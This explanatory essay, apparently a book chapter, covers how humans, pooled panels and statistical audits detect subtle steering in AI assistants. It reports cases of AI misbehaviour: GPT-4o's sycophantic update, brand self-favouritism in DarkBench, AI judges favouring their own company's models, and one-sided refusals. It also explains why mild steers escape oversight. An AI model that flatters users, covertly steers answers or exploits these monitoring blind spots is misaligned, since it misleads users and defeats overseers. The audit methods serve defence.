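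Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This happened even in a later group whose members earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. Long answers make this easy because they contain many claims. A freelancer who checks three claims and finds them correct may trust the conclusion, even though the mistake is in a fourth.

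The research had some value. Over the whole process, people moved less toward the AI's wrong answers than toward its right ones, so they did tell them apart to some degree. Confirmation bias may also not explain all of the misplaced confidence. A legal question that misleads an AI may also mislead a careful person with a search engine, because the obvious sources suggest the wrong answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare how people research the same questions with and without seeing the AI's answer first.

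Fact-checking a steered answer can give the same false reassurance. A customer who confirms each of the kettle assistant's claims may become more confident that the advice is fair. Checking helps only if the customer also looks up the kettles lower on the list.

The AI's advice on what to research didn't help. Half of the freelancers received a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4 for evaluating its own answer. They got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for the others. In the first wave of 67 people, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would guide a non-expert's research productively, so a better list might have helped. Still, a checklist written by the model under inspection determines where the overseer looks, which would be dangerous if the model were steered.

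Ten other freelancers researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They averaged 73%, the same as people who saw one, but their scores varied far more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. In the groups that saw GPT-4's answers, scores clustered near its own 75%, as they would if people mostly repeated its answers. Ten people are too few to prove much, but the pattern suggests that seeing the AI's answer first helps weak researchers and may hinder strong ones. An organisation could ask its best overseers to write down what a fair answer should cover before they read the one they are judging.

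By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who could question a model did better than either the model or unaided people. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to be right. The successful participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, so it offers less protection as models learn more.

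## Finding a small steer by pooling many outputs and many people

Comparison answers, warnings and research time help one person judge one answer. An organisation can also combine the judgments of many people, or count what a model does across many answers. Either method can measure a bias that nobody could see in a single answer.

### How weak judgments add up

Suppose that n people each read a different answer from the same assistant and rate how biased it seems. In the signal detection model, their ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and average 0 if the assistant is fair or d′ if it is steered. Taking the mean of the ratings keeps that gap the same but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√n, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The panel's sensitivity is therefore

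pooled d′ = d′√n.

An organisation might want a panel that catches a steered assistant 90% of the time and wrongly flags a fair one 5% of the time. This requires a d′ of z(0.90) − z(0.05), or about 2.93. If each person has a d′ of 0.25, roughly the average for people judging whether someone is lying, the panel needs (2.93/0.25)² ≈ 137 people.

The estimate of 137 people assumes that the organisation already knows how people rate fair answers. If it has to find out from a second panel, each panel needs about 274 people. Yes-or-no answers are less informative than ratings, so using them would raise the 137 to about 215 with a neutral criterion, and to about 305 with a criterion of 1, which is roughly how reluctant Salvi and colleagues' book shoppers were to report bias.

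The same reasoning applies to those shoppers, who reported bias only slightly more often with concealed persuasion (14.6%) than with the neutral assistant (10.7%). If the two rates are accurate, a study would need about 1,140 people per group, instead of about 400, to have an 80% chance of confirming the difference. A large shop could collect that many reports quickly, but it may itself be steering the assistant.

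### Judges who make the same mistakes

Errors cancel only if people make different ones. If all 137 people read the same honest review of a superb kettle, its enthusiasm pushes all their ratings up together. Reading the same news or working from the same rating guidelines can have a similar effect. If ρ is the average correlation between two people's errors, then

pooled d′ = d′√(n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

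With ρ at 0.1, 137 people provide as much information as nine independent ones, and their pooled d′ is 0.77 instead of 2.93. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the pooled value cannot exceed one person's d′ divided by √ρ, or about 0.8. Even at that ceiling, a panel with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch a steered assistant only a fifth of the time. Catching it 90% of the time would require a ρ below about 0.007, even with unlimited people.

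Correlation between judges is hard to notice in a small panel. Pooling three judges with a ρ of 0.1 multiplies d′ by 1.58, compared with 1.73 if they were independent, and few studies could detect the difference.

AI judges seem to share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven companies decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

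Kohli counted any departure from the majority view of 100 people as an error and deliberately included sentences on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar problem on a different task. When choosing the better of two answers, ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges.

Organisations can make human judges' errors less correlated by giving each person a different answer, so that one unusual answer doesn't affect everyone, and by recruiting from opposing political camps, so that some errors cancel. That is why it was informative that both Democrats and Republicans saw a left-wing slant in chatbots' answers.

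Pooling doesn't help when all the readers share a blind spot. If none of them knows that a relevant study exists, none will notice its omission, so each person's d′ is 0 and so is the panel's. If readers instead share a mistaken idea of what is neutral, a larger panel measures the lean more precisely but from the wrong starting point. Having the same people also rate unsteered answers, and comparing the two sets of ratings, removes this error because the mistaken idea affects both sets equally.

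### Counting answers

Auditors who know what to count don't need to rely on anyone's impressions. In the shopping experiment, word counts showed that sponsored books got longer descriptions, although most shoppers reported no bias. Counting the pairs on which Wu's reward models changed their choice revealed label damage that didn't show up in overall accuracy.

Suppose that a mild version of the kettle steer raises the favoured seller's share of first places from 20% to 25%. An auditor wants to distinguish this assistant from an even-handed version. The number of answers needed from each is approximately

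n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For shares of 25% and 20%, n is about 1,090.

Detecting the original steer, from 20% to 35%, would take about 135 answers per version, but detecting a steer of one percentage point would take more than 25,000. An auditor who already knows that the fair share is 20% can skip the even-handed version and detect the mild steer with about 530 answers from the suspect assistant.

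Software can collect millions of AI answers. Fortune (2025) reports that during the 2024 American presidential campaign, researchers asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day and gathered more than 16 million responses. Daily questioning can also show when a model's behaviour changed, which a single audit can't.

The questions need to vary, because answers to the same question resemble each other. Suppose an auditor asks 20 questions 55 times each, and answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.1. By the formula for correlated judges, those 1,100 answers contain about as much information as 170 independent ones.

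### Changing one detail at a time

Outside auditors rarely have an unsteered copy of the model for comparison. They can instead use matched prompts, asking the same question twice and changing only the party, brand or developer. Betley and colleagues did this by switching which AI company made the job offer. If the answers consistently favour one name across many pairs, the model leans towards it.

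A good match keeps the relevant facts the same. To test for brand bias between two kettles, an auditor should swap the brand names while leaving each kettle's price and rating unchanged. Otherwise, a preference for the better kettle could look like a preference for its brand.

In a 2026 experiment at the University of Waterloo, Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović used matched prompts to find a status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. They described policy dilemmas to six chatbots. In one dilemma, a political staffer asked whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. One chatbot advised against introducing the pause, but advised keeping it when the question presented it as an existing policy that the staffer might repeal.

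ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) tested chatbots on 24 scenarios, varying the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% and presenting each plan both as new and as existing. The chatbots supported existing plans about 70% of the time and new ones about 34% of the time. The study puts the odds of support at 7.5 times higher for existing plans. The two averages imply an odds ratio of only about 4.5, probably because the study's figure compares the two framings within each scenario. Differences between chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in answers, so a second opinion from another chatbot would seldom expose the bias.

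Some of the difference may be reasonable, since repealing a policy can be disruptive and an existing policy may have had good reasons behind it. But a staffer who asks the question only one way can't tell that the other wording would have reversed the advice. Someone who thought to compare the two wordings could normally detect a gap of 36 percentage points with about 30 answers to each.

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for bias without matched prompts. It uses 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of manipulative behaviour in chatbots. One is brand bias, defined as making the chatbot's own company or products seem better. For example, a model made by Meta might put Meta's Llama first when a user asks for a ranking of chatbots. Three AI models judged the answers, and experts in manipulative software design reviewed them.

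Across 14 models from 2024 and earlier, the judges found brand bias in 29% of answers on average, ranging from 1% for Mistral 7B to 64% for GPT-4. The prompts were designed to elicit brand bias, so these figures don't show how often ordinary users met it. The test also had no matched comparison. If models from other companies also ranked Llama first, Llama's ranking of itself as first might reflect its quality. Finke and Casper dealt with this by comparing each company's models with those of other companies.

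The judges weren't neutral either, as Google's Gemini judged answers from Gemini models more leniently than the other two judges did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in tests of factual accuracy, AI judges marked wrong answers as correct when they had made the same mistake, and inflated scores especially for models from their own company. An AI judge with the same slant as the model it is grading might similarly rate slanted answers as neutral.

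### Company tests of political bias

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish tests of how fairly their models handle politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing political perspectives, such as requests to argue for the Democratic and Republican approaches to healthcare. A Claude model then judges whether the two answers in each pair are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair with three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

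In the 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison wasn't entirely equal, because Claude ran with a system prompt that told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced 99% for its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku 5.5 models in October 2026.

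High scores on this test make gross favouritism unlikely, but they are weak evidence against a small steer. A model could write slightly warmer prose for one party in every pair and still score 100% if the grader judged each pair comparable. The score also doesn't show which party the failures favoured. At 98.3%, about 23 of the 1,350 pairs fail. If those failures split evenly between the parties, the model is inconsistent but not steered. If 17 or more favoured the same party, chance would be unlikely to explain the imbalance.

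In a more sensitive version, the grader would rate how far each pair leans and in which direction, and the ratings would then be averaged. With 1,350 independent pairs, a consistent lean of a tenth of a standard deviation would produce a pooled d′ of 0.1 × √1,350, or about 3.7. The grader would miss that lean in almost any single pair, but it would show in the average. This would fail if the grader shared the lean.

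Anthropic checked whether the results depended on the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of individual pairs, whereas human graders in a similar test agreed with each other on 85%. But the six models' scores averaged about 90%, and two graders who each passed 90% of pairs at random would agree on 82%. Agreement above that level could come from shared errors. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

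The Stochastic Parrot, an automated news site, ran its own matched test with 36 pairs. Two AI judges from outside Anthropic rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. With so few pairs, a score of 34 is consistent with a true rate as low as 82%, so the test can't confirm a figure of 99%. The test was better at finding a large asymmetry. When given each version of a request for an email to a neighbour ten times, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna refused the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once.

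OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of the company's own models that uses about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grader model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating personal opinions, covering one side more fully, and refusing to answer without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and up to 0.107, respectively, and GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower.

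These questions differ in subject as well as slant, so differences between the answers could come from either. On the topic of family, the neutral question is "Are young moms happy?", while the charged conservative one is about why women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. The test is better suited to showing how models respond to loaded questions. Charged liberal wording reduced the objectivity of their answers more than charged conservative wording did.

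OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate could be much higher among answers to political questions. If 1% of responses were political, for example, up to 1% of those could be biased. The estimate also relies on a grader that may miss a mild lean in a single response. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), updated that October, still refers to the 2025 test and gives no newer scores.

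### Neutrality, topic and access

Outside audits of the same companies' models have reached very different conclusions. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races and told them to name one candidate. Schaul tested models for The Washington Post in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026). AInauten, which summarised that test, says answers were limited to 30 words. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts on Swedish politics. The table includes Anthropic's 2025 test for comparison.

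| Task | OpenAI's model | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Name one candidate in a US race (Convovo) | GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of answers | Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% |
| Answer a political question in 30 words (Washington Post) | GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers | Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones |
| Write analyses, arguments and posts on 107 Swedish issues (Chalmers) | Mostly neutral and balanced | Stood apart on migration, crime and gender |
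| Respond to paired requests from opposing sides (Anthropic) | GPT-5 scored 89% for even-handedness | Grok 4 scored 96% |

The model versions differ, but differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. A model that normally presents both sides can't when it must name one candidate, and it has little room to in 30 words. The word limit alone doesn't force a one-sided answer, though, since Gemini 3.1 Pro included arguments from both sides more than 90% of the time in the Post's test.

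Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, found that models' measured political leaning depends on the task, even within one country. On a Swiss policy questionnaire, 66 models leaned left, but when asked to vote in actual referenda, they were closest to centrist parties. Two models voted no on 83–94% of proposals, at similar rates for progressive and conservative ones. Someone using only the questionnaire would have missed that caution or mistaken it for a political slant.

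Every audit also needs a reference point for neutrality. For five equally good kettles, the obvious one is an equal share each, but politics has no such obvious reference point. Chalmers compared models with the positions of the Swedish parties and found most models near the middle, but a fair account of the evidence on an issue needn't fall midway between the parties. Anthropic's test requires equal treatment of opposing requests, even though one side may have better evidence. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate objectivity, but even those did not score zero for bias under its strict grading. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias".

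An audit can also miss a steer by testing the wrong topics. A model steered on one economic policy could pass every test on abortion, immigration and healthcare. The researchers who ran the status quo experiment knew of no earlier test for that bias in chatbots' climate advice, even though the bias was large. Testing many topics requires more answers on each one, because an auditor who checks 100 unbiased topics at the 5% level will get about five false alarms. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm near 5% would raise the number of answers needed per version on each topic from 1,090 to about 2,600.

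Finally, auditors need access to the system that people actually use. OpenAI objected that Convovo had tested its model through a developer interface, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The objection is fair, but it also means that such audits can't show that ChatGPT is unbiased. Kran and colleagues also couldn't systematically test commercial chatbots' private system prompts. If an airline-booking site's system prompt tells a model to favour sponsored flights, an audit of the model without that prompt won't detect that bias.

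### Flattery that passed the tests

OpenAI had full access to its own system and still released a model that conspicuously flattered users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it introduced an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that praised people too readily, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

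The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the user ratings probably made the problem worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests of the new version's behaviour generally looked good. A small number of users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares feedback and usage between versions. None of the release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, although they had no instructions to look for flattery and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

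The A/B test pooled many people's judgments but measured whether they liked the answers. Since people often like flattery, adding more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update. A matched test could have measured flattery without relying on users' preferences, for example by asking the model for feedback on the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. Consistently higher praise for the user's version would have been evidence of flattery.

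Users exposed the problem within days. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports complaints that the model had become obsequious. OpenAI monitored feedback and internal data over the weekend and concluded by Sunday, 27 April, that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version of the model on Monday.

ChatGPT's users had advantages over the participants in experiments where people rarely noticed flattery. The users could compare the new version with the one they had used days earlier, and there were so many of them that many people would notice even if they were a small proportion of the total. The change was also sudden and strong. If the same amount of flattery had built up over a year of small updates, users would have had no clear point of comparison.

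An even more blatant case came in May 2025, when Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. Its maker, xAI, blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Anyone who asked about baseball and got an answer about South African politics could tell something was wrong. An instruction to slant answers slightly when users asked about South Africa would have been much harder to catch.

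Public incidents like these are a biased sample, because a steer is recorded only if someone notices it. Suppose there were 10 blatant steers and 100 mild ones, and people noticed 90% of the blatant ones but only 5% of the mild ones. The record would contain 9 blatant steers and 5 mild ones, so most known cases would be blatant even though mild ones were ten times as common. Developers could estimate how many steers they miss by planting steers of known strengths in test models and recording how many their auditors find.
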